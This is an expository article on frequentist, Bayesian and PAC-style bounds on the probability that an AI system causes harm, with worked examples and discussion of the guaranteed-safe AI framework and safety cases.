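# Bayesian, frequentist and PAC guarantees on the probability of harm

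## What a bound on harm claims

A bound on harm is a statement that the probability that a system will cause a harmful outcome does not exceed a given number. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices have long used such figures, and some researchers want developers of advanced AI systems to produce them too. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that society could then set a required level of safety in plain terms, such as the yearly frequency of accidents of a given size, and hold developers to it. The methods for computing these bounds come from classical statistics, Bayesian statistics, learning theory and control engineering. These fields use the word "probability" differently, so two bounds with the same number can mean different things.

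### Harm events, harm rates and the sample

A *harm event* is an outcome that the safety specification (the rule for what the system must not bring about) forbids. Testers record for each trial whether one occurred. Deciding what to forbid is difficult. Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a causal definition: an action harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than would normally be expected in that situation, and some other action would have led to a better one. On this definition, a medical chatbot that gives useless advice to a patient who recovers anyway has done no harm, while one that talks the patient out of a working treatment has. They offer the definition as a starting point and admit that applying it in a realistic model of the world would be very hard. Someone must settle what counts as harm before the statistics can begin. If testers then label trials wrongly, the bound limits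 the rate of outcomes they label as harm, which may differ from the rate of actual harm.

The *harm rate*, written p, is the unknown probability of a harm event in one trial under stated conditions. Both the trial and the conditions need to be specified, because one harm event per thousand conversations is very different from one per thousand hours of autonomous work. A system with a harm rate of 0.001 per conversation still produces about a thousand harm events a day if it handles a million conversations a day.

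Suppose a developer runs 3,000 test trials and sees no harm event. These trials are the *sample*. The observed share of harm is zero, but p may still be above zero. If the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no harm in all 3,000 is (1 − p)^3000. Read as a function of p, this expression is the *likelihood*, the probability of the observed data for each candidate value of the harm rate. With p = 0.0001 it is about 74%, so a system with that harm rate would usually produce a sample with no harm. With p = 0.002 it is about 0.25%.

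Most of the methods assume that trials are *i.i.d.*, meaning independent draws from one fixed distribution. Some assume only that trials are *exchangeable*, meaning that their joint distribution does not change when they are reordered. Trials that are i.i.d. are always exchangeable, but exchangeable trials need not be i.i.d. Suppose the developer tosses a coin to pick one of two versions of the system and runs all 3,000 trials on that version. The trials are exchangeable because their order carries no information. They are not independent, because harm in one trial is evidence that the coin picked the worse version, which makes harm in another trial more likely.

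### Two numbers in one sentence

The developer wants to report that "the harm rate is below 0.001 with 95% probability". The 0.001 is the *risk level*, ε, the claimed upper limit on the harm rate. The remaining 5% is the *failure level*, δ = 0.05, the allowed probability that the bound is wrong.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) concede in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* that it is confusing to attach a probability to a claim that already contains one. They explain the idea by comparing it with weather forecasting. A forecaster predicts a sunny day, and past records show that such predictions fail one time in twenty. If the record is a guide to the future, the forecaster can add "and I am 95% confident". The 95% describes the forecasting process, and it would remain a separate number even if the forecast were itself a probability of sun.

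The two numbers trade off. Barrett and colleagues contrast a developer who claims with modest confidence that a system poses no cyber risk, and one who makes a weaker claim with higher confidence, that the probability of damage above a given sum of money or number of lives is at most a given percentage. In the running example, the same 3,000 clean trials support a smaller ε only if the developer accepts a larger δ.

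δ allows for an unlucky sample or, in a Bayesian analysis, for the probability that the true value lies above the bound, but not for mislabelled trials, hidden dependence between trials, or *distribution shift*, a difference between the distribution that produced the evidence and the one met in use. Such doubts add up quickly. Barrett and colleagues took a small fragment of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy) with seven components, treated the components as independent and all necessary, and found that 95% confidence in the whole required 99.3% in each. If a developer who needs 95% confidence overall uses the full 5% for sampling error, there is no allowance for the other doubts.

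### Three readings of the 95%

*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026), a review of how physicists and machine-learning researchers express uncertainty, states what is fixed and what is random for each kind of probability claim. The developer's sentence specifies neither, and it has three possible readings.

Suppose that the data set is random. The harm rate is then a fixed number that nobody knows, and the 95% describes a procedure. Imagine many developers who each run 3,000 fresh trials on the same system and each compute an upper bound U from their own data D by the same recipe. The recipe yields a *confidence bound* if

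P( p ≤ U(D) ) ≥ 1 − δ for every possible p,

where the probability runs over the data sets. The share of data sets for which the bound is right is the procedure's *coverage*. Once the developer has a particular set of results, the bound of 0.001 either lies above the true rate or does not, and the 95% still belongs to the recipe. A developer who watches the results come in and stops when the bound looks good may lose the coverage. A *confidence sequence* avoids this: it is a series of confidence bounds that are all right at once with probability 1 − δ, however often one looks or stops.

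Learning theorists also take their probability from the sampling of the data. Under a *PAC guarantee* ("probably approximately correct"), the error or harm rate is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample. Haußmann and colleagues give a form that bounds a model's average loss on new cases, which is the harm rate if the loss is 1 for a harm event and 0 otherwise. The bound loosens as the class of candidate models grows, because it has to hold for whichever model the developer chooses after seeing the data. Control engineers use a related method called the scenario approach. They tune a design against sampled conditions and then bound the probability that it breaks a *chance constraint*, a requirement that the design violate some condition with probability at most ε. They write β for δ.

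A Bayesian holds the data fixed and treats the unknown harm rate as random, in the sense that a probability distribution expresses what one knows about it. The *prior* is that distribution before the data and the *posterior* is the distribution after them. Bayes' rule connects the two:

posterior(p) ∝ prior(p) × (1 − p)^3000,

where the sign ∝ means "equal up to a constant that makes the total 1". A *credible bound* is the value below which the harm rate lies with posterior probability 1 − δ. This is probably what most people hear in the developer's sentence: given these 3,000 clean trials, how likely is it that the rate is low? The answer depends on the prior, and Haußmann and colleagues warn that the dependence is strongest in small samples. Three thousand trials sound like many, but with no harm event among them they do little to distinguish a rate of 0.0001 from a rate of 0.00001.

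The Bayesian answer also depends on the likelihood. In a case of *misspecification*, where no hypothesis under consideration is true, a posterior can settle firmly on a wrong answer. Failures that come in clusters would do this to a model that treats trials as independent. (In PAC-Bayes, a branch of PAC theory, "prior" and "posterior" mean something looser: any distribution over predictors chosen without the data, and any chosen with them.)

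Someone about to start conversation number 3,001 is instead concerned with that one conversation. Here the next case is random. A Bayesian predicts it by averaging p over the posterior, which gives a single probability of harm with no separate δ. Conformal prediction uses no prior and constructs a set of outcomes that contains the next outcome with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the next case is exchangeable with the earlier ones. Haußmann and colleagues stress that this coverage is an average over cases. No method can guarantee the same coverage for every particular kind of input without assumptions about the distribution.

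A reader who applies the developer's 95% to the next case gets a far weaker claim, since a 5% chance of harm is fifty times 0.001. The credible reading also allows a chance that high. If the harm rate is below 0.001 with posterior probability 95%, and nothing limits the rate in the remaining 5%, the probability of harm in the next trial could be as high as 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1, or about 0.051. Barrett and colleagues write the belief that a deployed system will be safe as an unspecified function of the probability in the claim and the confidence in it. This sum gives the worst case of that function.

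| What is random | Where the reading occurs | What 95% means for the 3,000 clean trials | What it assumes about how trials arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data set | Confidence bounds, PAC bounds, the scenario approach | The recipe gives a bound at or above the true harm rate in at least 95% of repeated data sets | Typically i.i.d. trials; no prior on the harm rate |
| The unknown harm rate | Credible bounds | Given these trials, at least 95% of the posterior lies below 0.001 | A prior, and a likelihood that describes how trials arise at each harm rate (here, independently) |
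| The next case | Conformal prediction, Bayesian prediction | The next outcome falls in the predicted set with probability at least 95% | Exchangeability with the test trials, or a prior and a likelihood |

People conflate these readings partly because the figures often agree. By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the influence of the prior fades as data accumulate, and credible and confidence intervals come to coincide if the model is correct and sufficiently regular. Haußmann and colleagues illustrate this with a yes-or-no variable whose true probability is 0.35 and samples of up to 10,000. The theorem offers some reassurance for common events but less for rare harms. After 3,000 trials without harm, the estimated rate is exactly zero, the lowest possible value, and the theorem's bell-shaped approximation centred there would have no width.

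Even careful writers mix Bayesian and frequentist readings. Barrett and colleagues define confidence as a degree of belief, which is Bayesian, but explain it with a forecaster's hit rate, which is closer to frequentist coverage. The difference hardly matters for weather, where the record is long and tomorrow resembles the days in it, but it can matter for a new AI system, which has no such record.

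### The guaranteed-safe AI framework

Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that testing alone can support strong claims about advanced systems. Their alternative, *guaranteed safe AI*, is a family of approaches with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world; in the probabilistic case, it is a hypothesis that assigns probabilities to observations and to harm. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* checks whether the system meets the specification, relative to the world model, and produces a quantitative guarantee. One example is an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires it to reject sequences that could be used to make pathogens or toxins, the world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the system must verify that the risk from each sequence stays below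 a conservative limit.

Their definition allows several forms of guarantee, including a proof, a bound on a probability and an asymptotic guarantee, which holds only in the limit of unlimited data or computation. They also rank verifiers from level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to level 10 (a proof short enough for people to read and check). Ad hoc tests are at level 1, inference that converges only in the limit is at level 6, and a sound upper bound on the probability of failure is at level 9. They want level 8 or higher for strong guarantees, which is more than their definition requires.

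The British funding agency ARIA widened its criteria in a similar way. Its *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis V1* (2024) set out the rule that a system may be deployed if, for every plausible initial condition of its environment, the probability of an unsafe course of events is at most a given percentage. *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) extended the scope from sound bounds to estimates that are correct only asymptotically, provided their developers include adversarial training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proves an asymptotic guarantee: a trained predictor converges to the Bayesian posterior as training continues, but its error rate need not fall steadily while data and computation are finite. Convergence alone therefore does not give an ε or δ for the predictor at the time of deployment.

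None of this is yet available for the most capable systems. In *The Singapore Consensus*, a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) judged that quantitative verification could not yet give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. ARIA had hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a verified "gatekeeper", but its programme has since turned to tools for formal verification. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme thesis as of May 2026, that it did so because AI progress outran expectations and timely international consensus became less likely. The plan still includes upper bounds on the probability of harm, now measured against what would have happened if the system had done nothing.

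Even a finite-sample probabilistic bound leaves open what its probability refers to. Dalrymple and colleagues illustrate empirical assessment with a self-driving car that covers a million miles without an intervention, from which they conclude that the failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. They do not say how probable this is, or in which sense. If failures occur independently, a car that averages one failure per million miles still has about a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one, so a reader would be wrong to take "probably" to mean 95% confidence. A Bayesian with a favourable prior might still be justified in saying "probably".

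The formal version of their definition has the same gap. The specification assigns each pair of system and world model a value between 0 and 1, the verifier computes or estimates that value, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible set. The permissible set can encode ε, but nothing in the definition corresponds to δ, although a footnote allows the verifier to use random numbers, in which case its result may be wrong by chance.

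Two verifiers could therefore issue the developer's sentence with different meanings. One simulates 3,000 runs in a single world model, sees no harm and reports a confidence bound, where the 95% refers to chance variation in the simulated runs. The other holds a posterior over many world models, computes the harm rate in each, and finds that models with 95% of the weight put it below 0.001. This is a credible bound, and Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the framework, has since worked with others on bounds from such a posterior. A verifier that averages over the same posterior would instead report a single probability of harm in the next case, with no separate 95%. The framework also permits a set of world models without weights, to represent what its proponents call Knightian uncertainty, where one cannot assign probabilities at all. A cautious verifier would then report the highest harm rate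 in the set.

All these figures are relative to the world model, which may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues account for this in a footnote by adding another probability. If the model errs with probability at most 0.001 at each step, a specification proved over 100 steps should hold in the real world with probability at least 0.999^100, or about 90%. They describe this as what one "should believe", so this probability is a degree of belief, even when the verifier's guarantee is a proof.

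## Confidence bounds from repeated trials

The simplest way for a developer to bound a harm rate is to count the harm events in a set of trials and rule out the rates that would make a count that low unlikely. The highest remaining rate is a confidence bound, and calculating it requires no world model or prior.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that n independent trials, all with harm rate p, produce no harm event. The probability of such a clean sample is (1 − p)^n, which falls as p rises. At some value of p it reaches the failure level δ, and the developer takes that value as the upper bound:

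(1 − p)^n = δ

1 − p = δ^(1/n)

p = 1 − δ^(1/n)

For 3,000 trials and δ = 0.05, this gives a bound of 0.000998, which the developer rounds to 0.001. For δ = 0.01, the bound rises to 0.0015.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the first equation becomes np ≈ ln(1/δ). For a 95% bound, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3, so the bound is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons, crediting the statistician Hanley. For 20 patients it gives 15%, while the exact bound is 14%. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper limit ranged from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, depending on the series. They add that a small series has a higher limit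 because the surgeons had less evidence, not because the operation was more dangerous there.

Solving the same equation for n gives the number of clean trials needed for a risk level ε, which is ln δ / ln(1 − ε), rounded up. At 95% confidence, it takes 29 clean trials to bound the rate below 0.1, 299 for 0.01 and 2,995 for 0.001. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) lists these three counts and requires evaluators to fix the threshold before they test, as part of a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems that has not yet been validated. Each further tenfold reduction in the rate requires about ten times as many trials, which soon exceeds what anyone can run.

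The bound depends heavily on the trials being independent. In the earlier example, a developer tosses a coin to choose between two versions and runs all the trials on the one chosen. If one version never causes harm and the other has a harm rate of 0.01, the average rate is 0.005. At least half of all samples will contain no harm, and each of these will give an upper bound of 0.001, one fifth of the average rate.

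An upper bound is also a poor substitute for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a Bayesian critique, warns that cautious 95% bounds can backfire when used in further calculations, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the related point that the pessimism compounds when risks are combined. For example, if a system fails when any of its ten components fails, and each component has passed 3,000 independent trials, adding the ten bounds of 0.001 gives 0.01. But if the ten failure rates summed to more than 0.001, the probability of seeing no failures in any of the trials would have been below 5%. The data therefore support a 95% bound of 0.001 on the sum, ten times lower than the bound obtained by adding.

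### When some trials end in harm

If k of the n trials end in harm, the usual choice is the Clopper–Pearson bound, which dates from 1934. It is the value U that solves

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) U^j (1 − U)^(n − j) = δ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j trials out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer harm events if the harm rate is U. With k = 0 only the term (1 − U)^n remains, and the result is the zero-failure bound. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, gives an equivalent form that is easier to compute: U is the 1 − δ quantile of a Beta(k + 1, n − k) distribution. One harm event in 3,000 trials raises the 95% bound from 0.0010 to 0.0016, and two raise it to 0.0021.

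This bound has coverage of at least 1 − δ at every harm rate, because it falls below the true rate p only when the probability of observing that few harm events or fewer at rate p is less than δ. Coverage is often well above the nominal level. If the true rate is 0.0015, the bound is too low only when the sample has no harm events, since a single event raises it to 0.0016. The probability of such a sample is 1.1%, so coverage is 98.9%. If the true rate is 0.0005, the bound is never too low. Many statisticians consider the method too conservative for this reason, but Thulin notes that some regulators insist on exact intervals because their coverage cannot drop below the stated level.

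The textbook alternative, which adds and subtracts a multiple of the estimated standard error, is much worse for rare events. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated how often a nominal 95% interval of this kind contains a true rate of 0.005. It does so in 94.5% of samples with 591 trials, but in only 79.2% with 592. The drop occurs because, with the extra trial, the interval from a sample with exactly one event ends just below 0.005, so every such sample now misses the true rate. If 3,000 trials produce no harm, the textbook interval is the single point zero. At a harm rate of 0.0001, about 74% of samples of that size contain no harm, so the interval contains the true rate in at most 26% of samples.

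### Why Hoeffding's inequality gives a looser bound

Learning theorists often use Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to the average of any independent quantities that lie between 0 and 1. If p̂ is the observed share of harm events, then

P( p ≥ p̂ + t ) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

Setting the right side equal to δ gives t = √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ). For 3,000 clean trials and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.022, about 22 times the zero-failure bound. The developer would need roughly 1.5 million clean trials to reach 0.001 this way.

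The Hoeffding and zero-failure bounds are both valid, but they use different amounts of what the developer knows. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2021) explain in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* that Hoeffding-type bounds use only the range of possible values, so they have the same width whether the variance is large or small. That width must be large enough for a harm rate of one half, where a single trial has variance p(1 − p) = 0.25. At a harm rate of 0.001, the variance is about 250 times smaller. After 3,000 trials without harm, Hoeffding's inequality still fails to exclude a harm rate of 0.022 at 95% confidence, even though a system with that rate would have a probability of only about 10^−29 of producing this result. The Hoeffding width also shrinks only as 1/√n, whereas the zero-failure bound shrinks as 1/n.

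Hoeffding's inequality is more useful when testers give each trial a graded score between 0 and 1, because the Clopper–Pearson formula doesn't apply to such scores. But empirical Bernstein bounds, which estimate the variance from the data, are narrower when most scores are close together.

### What coverage guarantees

Coverage belongs to the procedure, and it can be far from the probability that the bound is right for the data in hand.

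Suppose a thousand developers each test a system whose harm rate is 0.0011. On average, about 37 of them see no harm event and report an upper bound of 0.000998, which is below the true rate. The other 963 see at least one harm event and report a bound of 0.0016 or more, which is above it. The procedure is therefore right about 96.3% of the time, as guaranteed, but it is wrong for every developer who sees no harm event.

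Bayesians object that a developer with a clean sample already has the data, so the procedure's performance on other data sets is irrelevant. The objection is stronger when the procedure ignores the data. A developer could roll a twenty-sided die instead of using the trials, and report that the harm rate is "at most 1" on nineteen faces and "exactly 0" on the twentieth. For every harm rate above zero, this procedure has 95% coverage, yet each report is either uninformative or false, and any reader can tell which. Kirschner, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing*, mention a similar construction, a random selection of 95% of the possible values, as a set with valid coverage and no practical use.

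Frequentists usually reply that coverage is a minimum requirement, and that one should also ask for the smallest sets that meet it, as Kirschner and colleagues do. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2020), in *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales*, formalise part of this demand by calling a procedure *inadmissible* if another valid procedure is never wider and sometimes narrower. This rules out the developer who always reports "at most 1", but not the die, because lowering any of its reports of 1 would push coverage below 95% for harm rates close to 1. To reject the die, one has to compare typical widths, on which it performs much worse, with an average bound of 0.95.

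Neither criterion helps the 37 developers with clean samples. The frequentist can only reply that the guarantee covered the thousand reports as a group, and that it held without anyone knowing how common such systems are. A Bayesian can do better for the clean samples, but only by supplying a prior for how common such systems are. If that prior is badly wrong, the Bayesian's bounds may be correct less than 95% of the time. The two seem to disagree about which question to answer, and calculation can't resolve that disagreement.

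### Stopping early and reporting the best

A guarantee about the whole record fails if the developer chooses which results to include. Ramdas and colleagues describe a laboratory that adds subjects one at a time and stops when the effect looks large enough, when the money runs out, or for reasons nobody could have listed in advance. Ordinary confidence intervals require a sample size chosen independently of the data, so they are not valid if the results influence when the laboratory stops.

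A developer who wants to claim a rate below 0.001 can check the bound repeatedly while no harm has occurred without raising the chance of a false claim. If the true rate is just above 0.001, the bound can fall below 0.001 only after about 3,000 trials without harm, which has a probability of 5%. The chance of a false claim rises above 5% if the developer responds to a harm event by testing further, recomputes the Clopper–Pearson bound and stops as soon as it reaches 0.001. The table gives the resulting error for a true rate just above 0.001.

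| Harm events after which the developer will still continue | Trials at which the bound reaches 0.001 with that many events | Chance of a wrong claim by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 5% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 7.6% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 9.4% |
| 5 | about 10,510 | 13% |

Each look on its own has about a 5% chance of error, but the developer gets several chances to obtain a bound that is too low, which is an error in the developer's favour. With an unlimited budget, the running 95% bound would certainly fall below the true rate eventually.

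Choosing among versions has the same effect, and faster. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions, each with a harm rate just above 0.001, and publishes the result for one that had a clean sample. Each version has a 5% chance of a clean sample, so the chance that at least one does is about 64%. The developer can correct for this by dividing δ among the versions, giving each δ = 0.05/20 = 0.0025. Then 3,000 clean trials support a bound of 0.0020, and all 20 bounds hold together with 95% confidence. The developer can instead pick one version and run 3,000 fresh trials on it, using the full δ = 0.05. Both corrections require an honest count of what was tried, which outsiders can rarely check.

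### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a more general remedy for early stopping. Ramdas and colleagues prove that a guarantee that all the bounds hold at once is equivalent to a guarantee that the bound holds at every stopping time, and even at a time picked afterwards. The second guarantee implies the first because "stop at the first wrong bound" is itself a stopping rule, so a method that is valid under every stopping rule must also limit the chance that any bound is wrong.

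The main tool is an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. Imagine a gambler who starts with a fortune of 1, plays only fair or unfavourable games and can never go into debt. Mathematicians call such a fortune a nonnegative supermartingale. Ville's inequality limits how often it can ever become large:

P( M_t ≥ 1/δ at some time t ) ≤ δ,

where M_t is the fortune after t rounds. For δ = 0.05, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most one in twenty. To see why, let the gambler leave the table on reaching 20. The expected fortune is still at most 1, so the probability of leaving with 20 or more can be at most 1/20.

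Waudby-Smith and Ramdas build such a fortune from Bayes' rule. They choose a prior over the harm rate before seeing any data, update it after each trial, and compute the *prior-posterior ratio*

R_t(p) = prior(p) / posterior_t(p).

By Bayes' rule this equals the probability of the data averaged over the prior, divided by their probability at harm rate p. Each new outcome x multiplies the ratio by m(x)/f(x), where m(x) is the probability that the current posterior gave to x and f(x) is its probability at rate p. If p is the true rate, outcome x really does occur with probability f(x), so the expected multiplier is

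Σ f(x) · m(x)/f(x) = Σ m(x) = 1.

At the true rate, then, the ratio behaves like a fortune in a fair game that starts at 1, and Ville's inequality applies. The chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The confidence sequence keeps every harm rate at which the ratio is still below 1/δ, which means every rate whose posterior density is at least δ times its prior density. (For a single sample of fixed size, the older and simpler Markov inequality is enough, and Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2020), in *Universal Inference*, use it to get a set of the same form.)

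With a uniform prior, the prior density is 1 everywhere. After n clean trials the posterior density is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n, so the developer keeps every p for which

(n + 1)(1 − p)^n ≥ δ.

The upper end is 1 − (δ/(n + 1))^(1/n). For 3,000 trials and δ = 0.05, this is 0.0037, nearly four times the zero-failure bound. The developer would need about 12,400 trials without harm to reach 0.001. In exchange, the developer may check the results after every trial, continue after a harm event, and stop for any reason.

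Requiring validity at every stopping time loosens the bound by that much under a uniform prior, but other choices loosen it less. A developer could announce in advance that the bound will be the zero-failure bound until the first harm event and 1 from then on. This is also a valid confidence sequence, and it gives 0.0010 on the running example. However, a single harm event, even in the ten-thousandth trial, would leave the developer with a bound that gives no information. A prior concentrated on low rates is a compromise. Replacing the uniform prior with Beta(1, 1000), which has a mean of about 0.001, lowers the bound for 3,000 clean trials to 0.0015.

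Changing the prior in this way cannot invalidate the coverage guarantee. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas require only that the prior be positive everywhere and that the developer choose it without looking at the data. The sequence is narrower when the prior is a better guess. They call it a "working" prior so that readers don't mistake the result for a Bayesian one. The distinction matters here because, under the uniform prior, the posterior probability that the harm rate is below 0.0037 is about 99.998% rather than 95%. Kirschner and colleagues give the same warning and state the main assumption, that the true distribution of outcomes is among those the model allows. Undetected clusters of failures would invalidate this guarantee, as they would the zero-failure bound.

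The developer can ensure that this assumption holds when sampling from a fixed, finite collection. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed their method for drawing items from such a collection in random order without replacement. The only randomness is in the order of the draws, so it does not matter how the items arose or whether they depend on one another. In their example of an opinion poll in a population of 1,000, where 650 people prefer one candidate, a typical run could stop after 123 calls. An AI developer could likewise label a log of past conversations in random order until the bound on the share of harmful ones is low enough. That bound applies only to the log, and extending it to next month's conversations requires a further assumption about how they will arise.

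## Credible bounds from a prior and data

To compute a credible bound on the harm rate, a developer must first state a prior. A beta prior is the most convenient choice for yes-or-no trials because the posterior is then also a beta distribution.

### Updating a beta prior

A Beta(a, b) distribution has a density proportional to

p^(a − 1) (1 − p)^(b − 1).

If k of n independent trials end in harm, the likelihood is proportional to p^k (1 − p)^(n − k). Multiplying it by the Beta(a, b) prior adds the exponents, so the posterior is Beta(a + k, b + n − k). The prior therefore acts roughly like a record of earlier trials, a of them harmful and b harmless.

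With a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), the posterior after 3,000 trials with no failures is Beta(1, 3001). Under this posterior, the probability that the rate exceeds u is (1 − u)^3001. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% credible bound of 0.000998, which equals the zero-failure confidence bound to three significant figures.

Whether a prior is uniform depends on how one expresses the unknown. A prior that is uniform over the harm rate is far from uniform over the average number of trials between harm events. Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule for choosing priors that gives consistent answers under any such change of scale. For yes-or-no trials it gives Beta(1/2, 1/2), whose density is proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)). The posterior after 3,000 clean trials is Beta(0.5, 3000.5), and the 95% bound falls to 0.00064. This bound is lower than the uniform prior's for the same data because Jeffreys' prior puts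 about 2% of its probability on rates below 0.001, while the uniform prior puts 0.1% there.

The distribution behind the Clopper–Pearson bound, Beta(k + 1, n − k), is exactly the posterior that results from the prior Beta(1, 0). That prior has a density proportional to 1/(1 − p), which rises so steeply near p = 1 that its total is infinite. Statisticians call such a prior *improper*, because it is not a probability distribution, although a single harmless trial is enough to make the posterior a proper one. A frequentist who reports the Clopper–Pearson bound thus gives the same number as a Bayesian with an extremely pessimistic prior. The uniform prior gives the Clopper–Pearson bound for a record with one extra harmless trial. For an upper bound on a harm rate, then, the two schools can agree on the likelihood and the arithmetic, and any numerical disagreement is about the prior. (The Clopper–Pearson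 lower bound corresponds to Beta(0, 1), so no single prior reproduces both ends of the interval.)

The infinite weight near p = 1 is needed for the guarantee to hold at every harm rate. If a system's harm rate is 1, it causes harm in all 3,000 trials. The Clopper–Pearson bound is then 1, which is correct, but the uniform prior gives a bound of 0.99998, which is too low. A developer can ignore this difference because nobody would deploy such a system.

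### Choosing the prior

The Bayesian justification for a credible bound concerns decisions. Ritmeester (2026), in *No prior over nuisance parameters is required for credible intervals*, describes probability as a willingness to bet. Someone who gives a claim a 95% probability should stake 95 on it to win anything more than 5. A person's decision rules are *coherent* in this sense only if they follow from a single distribution of beliefs, updated by Bayes' rule. A developer who believes the prior and the likelihood should therefore act on the credible bound.

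Default priors weaken the betting argument for credible bounds, as Ritmeester points out, because they need not express anyone's beliefs. A developer who really held a uniform prior over the harm rate would expect harm in half of all trials, and would probably not have run the tests. A bound computed from such a prior may still be useful, but the betting argument no longer supports it.

An informative prior raises a different problem, because it can substitute for trials that nobody ran. With the Beta(1, 1000) prior from the previous section, the credible bound after 3,000 clean trials is 0.00075, the same as the zero-failure bound for 4,000 clean trials. The prior therefore has the effect of 1,000 extra clean trials, and a regulator can fairly ask what justifies counting them. Tests of an earlier version might justify some of them if the two versions are similar enough. If the developer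 can defend only part of a prior, such as the probability that the rate is below some figure, the methods in the next section apply.

The posterior above uses only the number of harm events. Ritmeester proves that a person can coherently condition on such a summary if they have seen nothing else. A regulator who shares the prior and receives only "3,000 trials, no harm" can therefore adopt the 95% probability. An engineer who has read the transcripts and noticed forty near misses should not adopt it, because the posterior leaves out that evidence.

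### What a credible bound promises

Besides coherence, a credible bound has a frequency property. Suppose that each developer's system has a harm rate drawn from the prior, and that each developer then collects data and computes the bound U(D). Across all these developers, the bound is right with probability

∫ P( p ≤ U(D) | p ) prior(p) dp = 1 − δ.

The left side averages the coverage at each harm rate over the prior. To see why it equals 1 − δ, we can group the developers by the data they saw. In each group, the harm rates follow the posterior for those data, and by definition a share 1 − δ of the posterior lies below the bound. The bound therefore holds for a share 1 − δ of the developers in each group, and so for the same share of all developers.

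Unlike coverage, this guarantee holds among only the developers with clean samples, provided that harm rates follow the prior. It also holds when a developer stops early, because the reason for stopping does not affect the likelihood of the observed data.

But the guarantee may not hold at a particular harm rate. A system whose rate is just above 0.00064 has a 14.7% chance of producing 3,000 clean trials, and whenever it does, Jeffreys' prior gives a bound that is too low. Coverage at that rate is therefore about 85%. Coverage is 100% at rates below 0.00064, and averaging over the prior gives 95%. The guarantee also depends on the prior being right. If every system on the market had a harm rate of 0.0011 or more, the uniform prior would give a bound that is too low for every clean sample of 3,000.

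### When the data do not overrule the prior

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem says that credible and confidence intervals come to agree as data accumulate, provided that certain conditions hold. The model must be smooth and correct with a fixed number of parameters, the true value must lie inside the permitted range, and the prior must have positive density around that value. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, warn that people invoke such results without hesitation even in small samples, where they may not apply.

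For rare harms, the relevant sample size is the number of harm events. The table gives 95% upper bounds from 3,000 trials under two priors. The Clopper–Pearson bound matches the uniform-prior column to the precision shown.

| Harm events in 3,000 trials | Uniform prior | Jeffreys' prior | Jeffreys' bound as a share of the uniform one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00100 | 0.00064 | 64% |
| 1 | 0.00158 | 0.00130 | 82% |
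| 3 | 0.00258 | 0.00234 | 91% |
| 10 | 0.00565 | 0.00544 | 96% |

The relative gap between the bounds from the uniform prior and Jeffreys' prior closes as harm events accumulate, but persists if every trial is clean. After n clean trials, the uniform prior gives a bound of about 3.00/n and Jeffreys' prior gives about 1.92/n, so the second bound is still 64% of the first after three million clean trials.

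Convergence can also fail when there are many parameters. A developer with ten components, each with 3,000 failure-free trials, might put an independent uniform prior on each component's failure rate. If the system fails whenever any component does, these priors together imply an expected system failure rate of 99.9% before any trials. After the trials, the 95% credible bound on the sum of the ten rates is 0.0052, even though the previous section showed that the same data support a confidence bound of 0.001.

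The effect is far worse when the number of parameters grows with the data. Suppose the developer sorts inputs into 3,000 equally common categories, gives each its own harm rate with an independent uniform prior, and tests each category once. If no trial ends in harm, each category's posterior is Beta(1, 2), with a mean of one third. Averaging over 3,000 categories removes nearly all the uncertainty about the overall harm rate, so the posterior puts 95% probability on a rate between 32% and 34%. At a rate in that range, the probability of 3,000 trials without harm would be less than 1 in 10^500.

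An overly optimistic prior can make the bound understate the risk of harm. With Beta(1, 9999) for each category, the 95% bound on the overall rate is about 0.0001, and 300 harm events in the 3,000 trials would raise it only to 0.00011. This happens because the prior treats the categories as independent, so harm in one category doesn't change the estimates for the others. A hierarchical prior gives the categories an unknown common level, which the data can correct. David Freedman showed in the 1960s that in models with infinitely many parameters, a posterior can converge on the wrong answer even if the prior gives weight to every neighbourhood of the truth. He and Persi Diaconis found further examples in the 1980s.

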